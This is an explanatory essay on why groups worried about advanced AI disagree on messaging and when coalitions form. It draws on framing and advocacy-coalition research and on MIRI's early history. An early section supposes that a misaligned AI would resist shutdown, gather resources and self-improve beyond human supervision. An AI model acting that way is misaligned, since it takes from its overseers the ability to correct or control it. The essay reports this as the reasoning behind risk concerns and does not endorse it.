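# Why people worried about advanced AI have not agreed on one message, and when coalitions among them form

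## The groups, the disagreement and the possible explanations

Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers, company founders and campaigners have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction. They have never agreed on one message for the public or one request to governments. Some want legally required safety tests. Others want a pause, which is a temporary halt to building more capable AI, or a ban with no end date. Some work for AI companies, while others protest outside those companies' offices. The same companies also face critics who object to bias, lost jobs or the water that data centres use, and some of these critics regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

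In 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* that a "cacophony" of contradictory views and policy demands made it harder to deal with AI. In 2026, the heads of several rival companies were calling for a slowdown, but campaigns outside the companies still disagreed about what to ask for.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe

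The argument starts from the fact that several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations its training didn't cover. If it ended up with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, it would still have reason to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computers and influence, because those help with almost any goal. If it were also much more capable than the people overseeing it, they might not get a second chance to correct it.

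Researchers call the work of giving AI the aims its makers intend "alignment". People who expect disaster argued in a story carried by NHPR (2025), New Hampshire's public radio station, that the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder. Another worry is that AI systems could improve themselves without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement, too quickly for people to supervise them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Catastrophe could also come from an AI that obeys its user, for example if someone used it to make a biological weapon.

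People who accept the outline of this argument still give very different odds of human extinction. Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Sceptics dispute the argument itself. Schneier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see existential dangers coming in time to change course.

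### Claims, requests and coalitions

It helps to separate the claims in a message, which are statements that something is true, from what its writers want done. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is only a claim. A reader could believe it and still not know what to ask of a government.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has gathered 71,390 signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute introduces this request with a list of worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. Signers do not have to choose among them, so someone who fears unemployment and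 someone who fears extinction can both sign.

Many messages fall in between. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim is clear enough, but the request is vague, since a global priority could mean research grants or a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the later call for a prohibition as building on that sentence, but a person could consistently sign the 2023 statement and refuse the call for a prohibition.

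A shared message is a claim, a request or both that several groups state publicly in the same or nearly the same words. A coalition is a set of separate groups that act together for a stated purpose while keeping their own aims. Either can exist without the other. In 2025 the populist Republican Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both fought a proposal to penalise states for regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls this a "horseshoe coalition". Its members had no common account of what AI is or why it is dangerous.

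In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said within days of one another that AI development should slow. This was close to a shared request, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition among the firms and with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to any joint effort.

### The groups in late 2026

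AI-risk groups are people and organisations whose main worry is catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. Some of the best-placed people in these groups work inside AI companies. Seven senior staff left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. The case for joining such a company, as Justen sets it out, is that only a firm at the frontier can do the necessary research on the most advanced systems, shame its competitors into better practice, and alert governments when something goes wrong. Some Anthropic staff have written openly about their doubts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both firms, left the industry in September 2026 and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

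Researchers and policy organisations outside the companies ask for binding standards, such as compulsory tests and independent audits. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is an important funder of this wider field and has directed more than $530 million to AI risk since 2016. The companies now ask for some of the same things, so company safety staff and outside advocates of regulation are less distinct than they were. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework with common testing requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents.

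Groups seeking a pause or a ban think standards of that kind leave the main danger in place. PauseAI, a protest movement with national branches, holds the most visible street protests, though its crowds are small. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November to ask Germany to start negotiations on an international agreement against superintelligence. The branch also says 153 professors back an appeal for an AI safety agreement, so rally attendance is a poor measure of its support.

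The AI ethics community researches and campaigns on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. It took shape in the mid-2010s around research on fairness, including evidence of racial bias in facial recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020, is one of its best-known figures. Justen thinks this community has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that also objects to its energy use and its treatment of copyright. He discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, a journalism centre. The AI ethics community often disagrees with Coefficient's grantees, so his description of it deserves some caution.

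The newest arrivals are populist, labour and faith groups. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, populists on the American right fear for workers, families and local communities and distrust the small elite that controls the technology. Their proposals include limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data centre construction. Leaders of climate groups, civil rights organisations and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and by October it was organising rallies across 50 American cities and campuses for a freeze on AI development. Religious leaders signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the institute behind it named them in the title of its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

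Some of the public anger has no organisation behind it. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun discussed "AI populists" who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power. Most have protested or voted against data centres, but there have also been attacks, including a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house.

These groups mix in practice. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes an organiser from Stop the AI Race speaking at Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally, to a crowd with signs about water and data centres. But their messages can differ widely, as two London marches two weeks apart show. In late November hundreds of people marched with PauseAI's British branch for a pause, and in Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) one of them spoke of superintelligence arriving within a year or two. For the march planned for 5 December, Pull The Plug's *Let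 People Control AI* asked for regulation and democratic oversight. It gave misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and environmental damage as reasons, but did not list extinction.

### Five possible explanations

A researcher at an AI company might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still not sign the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. She may think 10% is too low to justify a prohibition, or that outside inspection of the companies would work better. She may fear for her job, dislike the people running the campaign, or expect the call to fail and embarrass everyone who backed it. All of these reasons are consistent with her not signing, so an outsider can infer very little from that alone and would need several kinds of evidence to tell them apart.

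The simplest explanation is that people have **different beliefs about the danger**. Alex Chalmers, in an essay excerpted in *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026), points out that nobody has seen a superintelligence or a fully automated economy. The available evidence doesn't settle the question, so people rely on philosophy, political intuition or group loyalty to reach a conclusion. They disagree, for instance, about whether intelligence brings good values with it and about how a society should act under uncertainty.

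If beliefs explain the split, people who estimate similar risks from AI should support similar requests, whoever employs them. Anonymous surveys and private interviews test this best, because public statements may be tactical. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts because many of their views had never been published. That sample can show a range of opinion, but it is too small to show reliably how common each view is. Publication data provide a check on what people say, because they show which problems researchers work on and whose work they cite.

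**Different remedies for the same danger.** Justen describes Yudkowsky's circle and Coefficient Giving's as both expecting powerful AI within about a decade and both fearing that it will end badly. They still attack each other in public. People who share these fears can disagree about remedies, such as those in Amodei's plan. He considers an international ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Agreeing on tests before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for self-improving AI would be harder still. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. Someone who believes that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone would expect such a slowdown only to delay that outcome.

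The documents are the most important evidence. If remedies are what divides people, many who signed a statement about extinction should have later declined to sign a call for a ban. The reasons they gave at the time would be better evidence than reasons they gave years later. Other fields offer a comparison, since scientists have sometimes agreed on a common text while disagreeing about policy.

**Dependence on AI companies for jobs, access or money.** Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. His stake, worth more than $500 million by Justen's account, reportedly moved into a separate non-profit vehicle in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, married one of Anthropic's founders and joined the company in January 2025.

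The effect of such ties on a message is harder to establish. The Anthropic researcher who gave odds of more than 10% evidently could make an alarming claim while working there, so employment may restrain what people ask for more than what they claim, if it restrains either. Critics have also argued that money has made messages more alarming. One of the journalists who wrote Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) argued that wealthy donors had made extinction too prominent, leaving too little attention for the working conditions of data labellers and the spread of deepfake pornography.

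Funding records and employment histories can show who depends on whom, but not whether that dependence changed anyone's mind, because people also choose employers and grantees whose views they already share. A better test is to compare what the same person asked for before joining a company, while working there and after leaving. Coxon's resignation is one such case, but a single case provides little evidence.

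**Distrust and separate identities.** Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an "apparent conflict" between people worried about AI's immediate harms and people worried about future risks. They note that the tension was already several years old when press coverage, open letters and social media posts made it more visible. Schneier observed that the camps use different words for their subject, with one speaking of safety and another of ethics or integrity. He saw the quarrel as partly a contest over power and over who should be held to account. If distrust and separate identities explain the disagreement, a group might refuse to sign a text it agrees with because of who else has signed it.

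That makes refusals especially informative, along with experiments that change only a message's source. There is some reason to doubt that old grudges explain everything. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, an online essay, divides the debate into "doomers", "realists" and "boosters" and finds that a different pair agrees on each of three issues. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, for example, while doomers and boosters agree that it is advancing very fast. If groups do change partners from issue to issue, their identities are less fixed than the word "tribe" suggests.

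**Some groups may think that one message would be bad strategy.** Different arguments may persuade a union member worried about layoffs and a physicist worried about extinction. If every group makes the same request and it fails, they can all lose credibility. A shared message can also become a popular slogan that means nothing. Justen notes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", and that rival camps use the phrase to argue both for and against selling China advanced chips. Campaigners have taken different approaches. PauseAI's German branch made a single request at the Brandenburg Gate, while Pull The Plug invited anyone concerned about the impacts of AI to march.

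Polls and message experiments can test whether an argument that persuades one audience alienates another, and histories of earlier campaigns can show whether uniting behind one demand helped. Neither can prove that strategy was the real motive. People are more comfortable citing strategy in public than admitting that they dislike a rival or fear losing a salary, so planning documents written before a decision are better evidence than explanations given afterward.

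## Theories of coalition, and the statistical studies that test them

Campaigners who agree that a problem is serious often quarrel over who caused it and what would fix it. Sociologists have studied these quarrels inside movements for peace, civil rights and the abolition of the death penalty. Political scientists have studied the looser alliances of officials, lobbyists and researchers that form around a policy area such as water. The two groups of scholars give different answers about how much people have to agree on before they can work together.

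### What groups inside a movement argue about

In this literature, a frame is an interpretation of events that suggests a response. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how activists construct frames and describes three tasks involved. Diagnosis identifies a problem and who or what is to blame, prognosis proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it, and motivation gives people a reason to act. Roughly, a message's claims belong to diagnosis and its requests belong to prognosis.

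People who agree about a problem may still disagree about what to blame for it. Two people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe might blame reckless executives, competition between companies, rivalry between countries or the way engineers train the systems. Someone who blames the executives may want new management, while someone who blames the training methods would expect new managers to fail in the same way. Benford and Snow cite some evidence that a group's diagnosis limits the remedies it finds reasonable, though they regard the matter as unsettled. People can also blame one party and be angry with another. In one survey, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with their own government.

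One of the main differences between organisations in the same movement is the remedy they seek. In the American movement against the death penalty, one wing campaigned to abolish capital punishment and the other went to court to save clients one at a time. The two wings still dealt with each other, and each recognised that it needed the other. Groups that ask for different things can therefore divide the work between them as well as feud, and either could happen when one AI group asks for a ban and another asks for tests.

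Benford and Snow use "frame dispute" for disagreements about diagnosis or prognosis, and "frame resonance dispute" for disagreements about which presentation would get the most people to join. Two campaigners who both want to ban superintelligence are having a resonance dispute if one wants to lead with extinction and the other with lost jobs. They could in principle settle it with a poll. If one of them thought the ban itself was a mistake, they would be having a frame dispute, which a poll wouldn't settle.

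A message is more likely to persuade when the organisation's conduct matches its words, events seem to bear the message out, the speaker has standing, and the message fits listeners' own experience. A company that warns about superintelligence while trying to build it is open to the obvious charge that its conduct contradicts its warning, and a campaign about extinction is hard to connect to listeners' experience. Stressing how severe and urgent a threat is may also weaken people's sense that they can do anything about it, as Benford found among nuclear disarmament activists.

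Gerhards and Rucht, two sociologists who compared West German protest campaigns, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more kinds of people if the problems are plausibly connected. Other studies found that broadening a frame set off internal fights about purity, efficiency and territory. An AI-risk group that adds data centres and copyright to its message might gain allies but lose some of its own members, and the theory doesn't predict which effect would be larger.

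Persuasiveness may also matter less than activists think. In a study of the American civil rights movement, Valocchi found that the "rights" frame prevailed over its rivals because of who controlled funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed. If AI-risk groups work the same way, the message with the richest backers may prevail, even if nobody changes their mind to please a donor.

### Which beliefs hold a coalition together

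The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. They designed it for long disputes that involve conflicting goals, technical uncertainty and several levels of government. Sabatier and Christopher Weible set out a revised version in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007). An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share certain beliefs about a policy area and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. It can include legislators, officials, journalists and researchers, even if they have never signed anything together. Most policy areas have two to five coalitions.

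The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, or the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area, such as Californian water, and cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and who should have authority. Secondary beliefs, which new evidence changes most easily, are narrower and concern matters such as the detailed rules of one programme or the causes of pollution in one city.

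On AI, a view about how far governments should restrain private business in general would be a deep core belief. Policy core beliefs would include views about whether loss of control is the most serious danger from AI and whether companies can be trusted to manage it. A view about how many days a company should have to report an incident would be a secondary belief.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that the middle tier, policy core beliefs, holds a coalition together. People look for allies who share these beliefs, and they can tolerate more disagreement about details. Allies don't need the same general politics. Sabatier and Weible point out that some conservatives who usually prefer markets accept a good deal of government intervention against water pollution, because they think markets fail there.

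Within the policy core, they expect the strongest bond to come from shared preferences about a proposal that affects the whole policy area and has divided people for years. Their example is whether to expand or prohibit oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Whether anyone should build superintelligence looks like a similar dispute. If so, people who want a ban and people who want careful development belong to different coalitions even when both fear extinction, though they could still cooperate on narrower matters. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, most participants want either to develop land or to preserve it, but the two sides might agree to restrict building on steep slopes that erode badly.

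The framework also tries to explain distrust. People remember defeats better than victories, and they interpret the same information differently depending on what they already believe. As a result, they tend to see opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. Sabatier and his colleagues call this the "devil shift", and it draws allies closer together and makes contact with opponents rarer. One could look for it among the AI camps by asking each how much influence the others have in government. If company safety staff and campaigners for a ban each said that the other dominated policy, at least one group would be overestimating its opponents' power.

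Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that shared beliefs don't by themselves explain coordination. People who want the same thing may each wait for someone else to do the work, which economists call the free-rider problem. Sabatier and Weible answered that trust makes working together easier, that the devil shift makes the cause seem more urgent, and that some coordination takes very little effort, such as watching what an ally does and acting to complement it. They acknowledged in 2007 that no empirical study had investigated these answers.

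Researchers also disagree about how much beliefs matter compared with material interests. Research on offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more to organisations with an economic purpose than to ideological ones. If the same is true in AI, commercial position would shape companies' requests more than those of campaign groups. But Weible's study of marine protected areas in California found that policy core beliefs predicted who worked with whom better than perceptions of power did. The fishers who opposed the protected areas still split into two subgroups, because recreational and commercial fishers blamed different causes for the problem.

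### Agreeing on an action and agreeing on a word

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Two judges with incompatible theories of free speech, for example, may still agree that a particular speaker should win. Members of a campaign can do the same if they stop debating whether AI will become superintelligent and ask whether a company should have to report a serious accident.

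Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for both agreements on particular practices and agreements on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech". Agreements on abstract formulas make it possible for a divided society to write a constitution, while agreements on particular practices let people live under it.

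In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to the divide between researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with its future risks. They argue that such an agreement, which does not require either side to accept the other's view of the future, is appropriate when a shared practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon.

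Stix and Maas give caution about publishing AI research that people could misuse as one example. Some researchers want it because they worry about criminals, misinformation and harm to vulnerable people, and others because they worry about what will happen when developers openly release much more advanced systems. Both groups could support the same norms. Stix and Maas see similar chances to cooperate on policies against AI-made disinformation and on the regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together for years. They also suggest rules to protect people from opaque systems that manipulate what they see and want. One side objects to surveillance and manipulation now, and the other fears that a future government could use such tools to entrench its own values permanently.

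Stix and Maas see three risks in agreeing on a policy without settling the underlying disagreement. Since nobody has examined that disagreement, nobody knows where cooperation will stop, and a new development in AI could end it suddenly. A quick agreement on one policy might also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. Finally, the parties could settle on something too vague to act on, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", rather than a specific policy such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because the parties give up their argument about principles and get no policy in return.

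A word can attract supporters because it is vague. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (Critch, 2023) describes about thirty conversations between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics, about what people meant by "consciousness". Critch recalled 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's body is. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Nearly everyone thought consciousness was valuable, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection while meaning different things by "conscious".

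Critch calls an alliance of this sort "conflationary", because it depends on people treating several meanings of a word as one. The more meanings people attach to the word, the larger the alliance can grow. It lasts only if its members resist attempts to define the word, since a definition would divide them into smaller groups. They may resist deliberately or just out of habit. Critch says people in AI may also be conflating different meanings of "safety" and "alignment", but he doesn't argue for this.

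His evidence is informal, since he took few notes and reported the answers from memory years later. One commenter found the idea helpful but thought the post's second half didn't argue especially well that an alliance around consciousness exists. That criticism seems fair, because the conversations show that people meant different things but not that anyone would have left an alliance after finding out.

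An incompletely theorised agreement and a conflationary alliance can look identical when they are signed, because in both, dissimilar groups sign one text and give different reasons for doing so. An observer could tell them apart by asking the signers, separately, to apply the text to a particular case. Suppose the text says that companies must not release unsafe AI, and the observer asks whether a company may release a model that passed its security tests but gives biased advice about loans. If the signers are surprised to find that they disagree, theirs was a conflationary alliance, which depended on their not noticing that they meant different things by "unsafe". If they all give the same answer for different reasons, they have an incompletely theorised agreement, which is real but shallow.

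Another test is to propose a definition. People with an incompletely theorised agreement should accept a more precise description of the action they want, though they may object to a preamble that explains why they want it. Members of a conflationary alliance would welcome a stirring preamble but see a definition as a threat. Drafting records would be useful evidence, particularly if they show that someone removed a definition to keep a signatory.

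Neither test is decisive. People sometimes leave a term undefined because they don't yet know enough to define it, which is reasonable for superintelligence. A constitution also leaves "freedom of speech" undefined, but its drafters know that people will disagree about it and set up courts to settle the cases. A petition on AI usually has no such procedure. The same petition can also contain both agreement and conflation, if its signers agree that governments should prohibit something but differ about what to prohibit.

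### Five groups and four requests

Groups can overlap a great deal in what they support and still have no request they all share. Suppose, as an invented example, that five groups are considering four requests, from mildest to strictest: companies must disclose the dangers they find, pass binding tests, pause if certain warning signs appear, or never build superintelligence. The groups differ on which requests they would publicly support.

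| Group | 1. Disclosure | 2. Binding tests | 3. Conditional pause | 4. Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E | no | no | yes | yes |
| Groups in favour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

D and E refuse the mildest request, disclosure, because they think it would reassure the public without making anyone safer. Each neighbouring pair can still campaign together: A and B for disclosure, B and C for disclosure or tests, C and D for tests or a pause, and D and E for a pause or a ban. Yet no request has the support of more than three groups. Someone who looked only at the pairs would see plenty of cooperation and might wonder why the five never issued a joint demand.

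All five groups could sign a statement that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, provided they all believe it, because it leaves out everything they disagree about. They could also all sign a call for "strong safeguards" if group A took that to mean disclosure and group E took it to mean a ban. That would be a conflationary alliance, and it would end when a legislator asked which safeguards they wanted.

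If E decided to accept binding tests as a first step, support for tests would rise from three groups to four, with only A outside, and the other totals would stay the same. E would still want a ban and hold the same opinion of the danger, but it would now think tests were worth signing. If A also accepted tests, all five groups would have a common request.

The wording of the reasons then affects who can support the text. If the text calls binding tests a first step towards a ban, B and C have to refuse, because neither supports a ban, and only D and E remain. If it says that binding tests are sufficient, E leaves again and D probably does too. A text that calls for the tests and gives neither reason keeps all four. Incompletely theorised agreements are useful in practice for this reason, which also explains why a group might fight hard over a sentence in the preamble that has no legal effect.

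Adding requests has a similar effect. If signers must endorse every item, only B and C will sign a text that asks for both disclosure and tests, even after E's change of mind. A long list of demands can therefore attract fewer groups than any single item on it. Letting signers choose which items to endorse would attract more groups, but then nobody could say what the coalition as a whole wanted.

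E's decision also depends on what it expects to happen after a law on tests passes. If the law makes a pause easier to win later, E gains by signing, but if legislators then consider the matter settled, E has helped to defeat its own aim. E and D could agree on every danger and remedy and still disagree about which will happen. The count also gives each group equal weight. If only A had access to ministers, the other four might do better to campaign for disclosure with A than for tests without it.

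### What studies of real coalitions have measured

Many things besides opinions determine whether groups work together. In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed research on how coalitions form, last and succeed, and identified five factors critical to their formation. Social ties come first on their list. If that is right, two AI groups whose staff know each other should cooperate more readily than two with identical views whose staff have never met. The review has no single sample or effect size, so it shows which factors recur in the research more clearly than how much each one matters.

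The Public Welfare Foundation, an American grantmaker, drew on this research in its review *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025). According to the review, coalition members who meet often and do a lot together may need similar beliefs, while loosely affiliated groups may not. In one study it cites, coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. The review also describes "coalitions of convenience", which form around one issue and suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. The alliance of Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren against penalties for states that regulate AI looks like one of these.

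The advocacy coalition framework makes a more precise prediction, and researchers have tested it by asking organisations what they believe and whom they work with. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) studied three issues that were fairly new to Swiss politics: fracking for gas in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. New issues are a hard case for the framework because people have had little time to settle their beliefs or find out who their allies are. There may also be little or no policy yet, and it may be unclear which level of government is responsible. Much of this is also true of superintelligence as a policy issue.

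The researchers surveyed ministries, parties, companies, environmental groups and universities. Replies came from 22 of 41 organisations on fracking, 47 of 66 on food waste and 37 of 59 on antibiotic resistance. Each organisation rated the importance of goals such as economic efficiency, public health and environmental protection, and the researchers treated these ratings as its policy core beliefs. Each also said which policy instruments it supported, from information campaigns to bans, and the researchers treated these answers as secondary beliefs. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the organisations into two clusters by their goals and, separately, into two clusters by their views on instruments.

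Finally, each organisation named the others with which it strongly coordinated. The table gives the share of possible ties that existed within each cluster. If the framework's prediction is correct, the clusters with similar goals should have the higher shares.

| Issue | Organisations | Ties within the two clusters with similar goals | Ties within the two clusters with similar views on instruments |
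|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking | 22 | 34% and 27% | 30% and 58% |
| Food waste | 47 | 29% and 17% | 20% and 30% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 37 | 19% and 14% | 16% and 35% |

On fracking and antibiotic resistance, organisations that agreed about policy instruments cooperated most densely. The food waste results were mixed, and Ingold and colleagues found no overall advantage for agreement about instruments there. Organisations also often worked across clusters. On antibiotic resistance, members of the smaller instrument cluster named 24% of their possible partners in the larger one, more than the 16% that the larger cluster's members named among themselves.

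The fracking case also shows how different goals can lead to the same request. When the researchers grouped organisations by their goals, six left-wing and green organisations formed their own cluster. When they grouped them by policy instruments instead, those six were part of a much larger cluster that supported restrictions on fracking. Only four organisations were outside that cluster, and all four opposed a ban.

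These percentages are based on small numbers of ties. The 58% figure is seven of the twelve possible ties among those four organisations, so one different answer would have moved it by about eight percentage points. The 35% for antibiotic resistance is seven ties out of twenty. The two goal clusters also had very similar goals on food waste and antibiotic resistance, which left little difference in beliefs for cooperation to reflect. The study is better evidence that shared goals aren't necessary for cooperation on a new issue than that they don't matter.

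Ingold and colleagues also note earlier findings that organisations work more closely with like-minded partners when a policy area is adversarial. Swiss politics, by contrast, has strong norms of consensus. The American argument over AI has become bitter, so core beliefs could well predict cooperation there better than they did for food waste in Switzerland.

All of this concerns which groups work together, not which succeed. On success, Benford and Snow singled out one systematic study, which Snow had carried out with Daniel Cress. It covered 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to any of four kinds of success. A clear account of the problem, the remedy or both appeared most often, and no other condition appeared in more than three of the six combinations. Benford and Snow warn that a single study hardly settles the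 question. The study also tested whether each organisation had a clear message of its own, so it can't show whether the 15 would have done better by adopting the same one.

Stix and Maas work from the assumption that researchers have significantly more influence on policy as a united front. They support it with three historical cases. In one, nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think this division may have reduced the field's influence. In the other two, scientists cooperated and policy followed. Three chosen cases can make the assumption plausible, but they can't show how often united groups fail or divided ones succeed.

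### Why winning coalitions can mislead

A few years earlier, Benford (1997) had made a broader complaint about his own field in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*. He wrote that researchers "tend to work backward from successful mobilization" to the messages activists had used, and then assume that the messages caused the success. Hardly anyone studied messages that failed. If losing campaigns used the same kinds of message just as often, those messages would not explain why other campaigns won.

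Comparing winners with losers is an improvement, but it leaves another problem, because groups choose which causes to join and may prefer those already winning. An invented example shows how far this can distort the comparison. Suppose 50 campaigns have popular aims and 50 have unpopular ones. Popular campaigns succeed 60% of the time and unpopular ones 20% of the time, whether or not they have allies. Because groups prefer likely winners, broad coalitions form around 40 of the popular campaigns and only 10 of the unpopular ones.

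The broad coalitions will then win 26 of their 50 campaigns, 24 of them popular and 2 unpopular. The campaigns without broad coalitions will win 14 of their 50, 6 of them popular and 8 unpopular. A researcher who compared 52% with 28% would conclude that coalitions nearly double the chance of success, even though the example assumes they have no effect.

Comparing popular campaigns only with other popular ones would remove the illusion. But the researcher has to measure popularity before the groups joined, and the groups may have known things that no poll recorded, such as a minister's private promise. The same problem affects any finding that diverse coalitions do better. When a business federation and a trade union both support a bill, it may pass because support from such different groups is persuasive, or they may equally have signed because the bill was moderate and likely to pass.

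The opposite bias is also possible. The devil shift should make groups seek allies when they think their opponent is powerful, and sometimes the opponent will be as powerful as they think. Coalitions would then be most common in the hardest fights, and a simple comparison would make them look useless even if they helped.

Timing gives some protection against both errors. If the groups joined first and legislators changed their positions afterwards, the coalition is a more plausible cause than if the groups joined a week before the vote. Even then, an accident or a scandal could have influenced both the groups and the legislators. Researchers would also need to find failed attempts to form coalitions, which seldom produce a signed statement.

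## How the early AI-risk community divided, 2000 to 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants the world to stop developing AI until researchers have solved alignment. But according to MIRI's history, its founders started it in 2000 to speed up AI development. By 2023, people who had gone to the same conferences and read the same essays were running AI companies, doing safety research inside them or campaigning to stop them. Their plans and posts from those years record what they disagreed about, in some cases before anyone had a salary at stake.

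### From building AI to warning about it

In the 1990s, transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities, gathered on internet mailing lists. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced on one of them, the Extropians list, a plan to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event he called the Singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set a target date of 2010 and proposed that programmers build an AI that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it surpassed everyone.

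Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent that if it came first. He was already making a race argument, that well-meaning people had to build something powerful before a dangerous technology arrived.

He also wrote that the easiest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians", and almost no one outside a technophile minority hearing about the project. He doubted that it would stay secret. He thought supporters should resist or evade the rules if governments tried to regulate AI, and that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

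That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he examined how to design an AI's goals so that it would be benevolent, but he still meant to build such an AI. When he announced the institute's tax-exempt status, he described its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly.

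By his own account, Yudkowsky's real change of mind came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realising that they could have killed everyone. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew it was safe. He also turned against an argument that he used to make and often heard from AI researchers, that a project which stopped to work on safety would lose to projects that didn't. He suspected that these researchers could vividly imagine losing the race but not killing six billion people.

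He wrote this account of his own change of mind six years later, and it is the only source for the date. The papers from 2000 and 2001 do support the order of events he describes, since their focus shifts from building AI quickly to building it with benevolent goals.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments under the essay. He took Yudkowsky to be proposing that people solve safety completely before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building an AI early if nobody knew it was safe.

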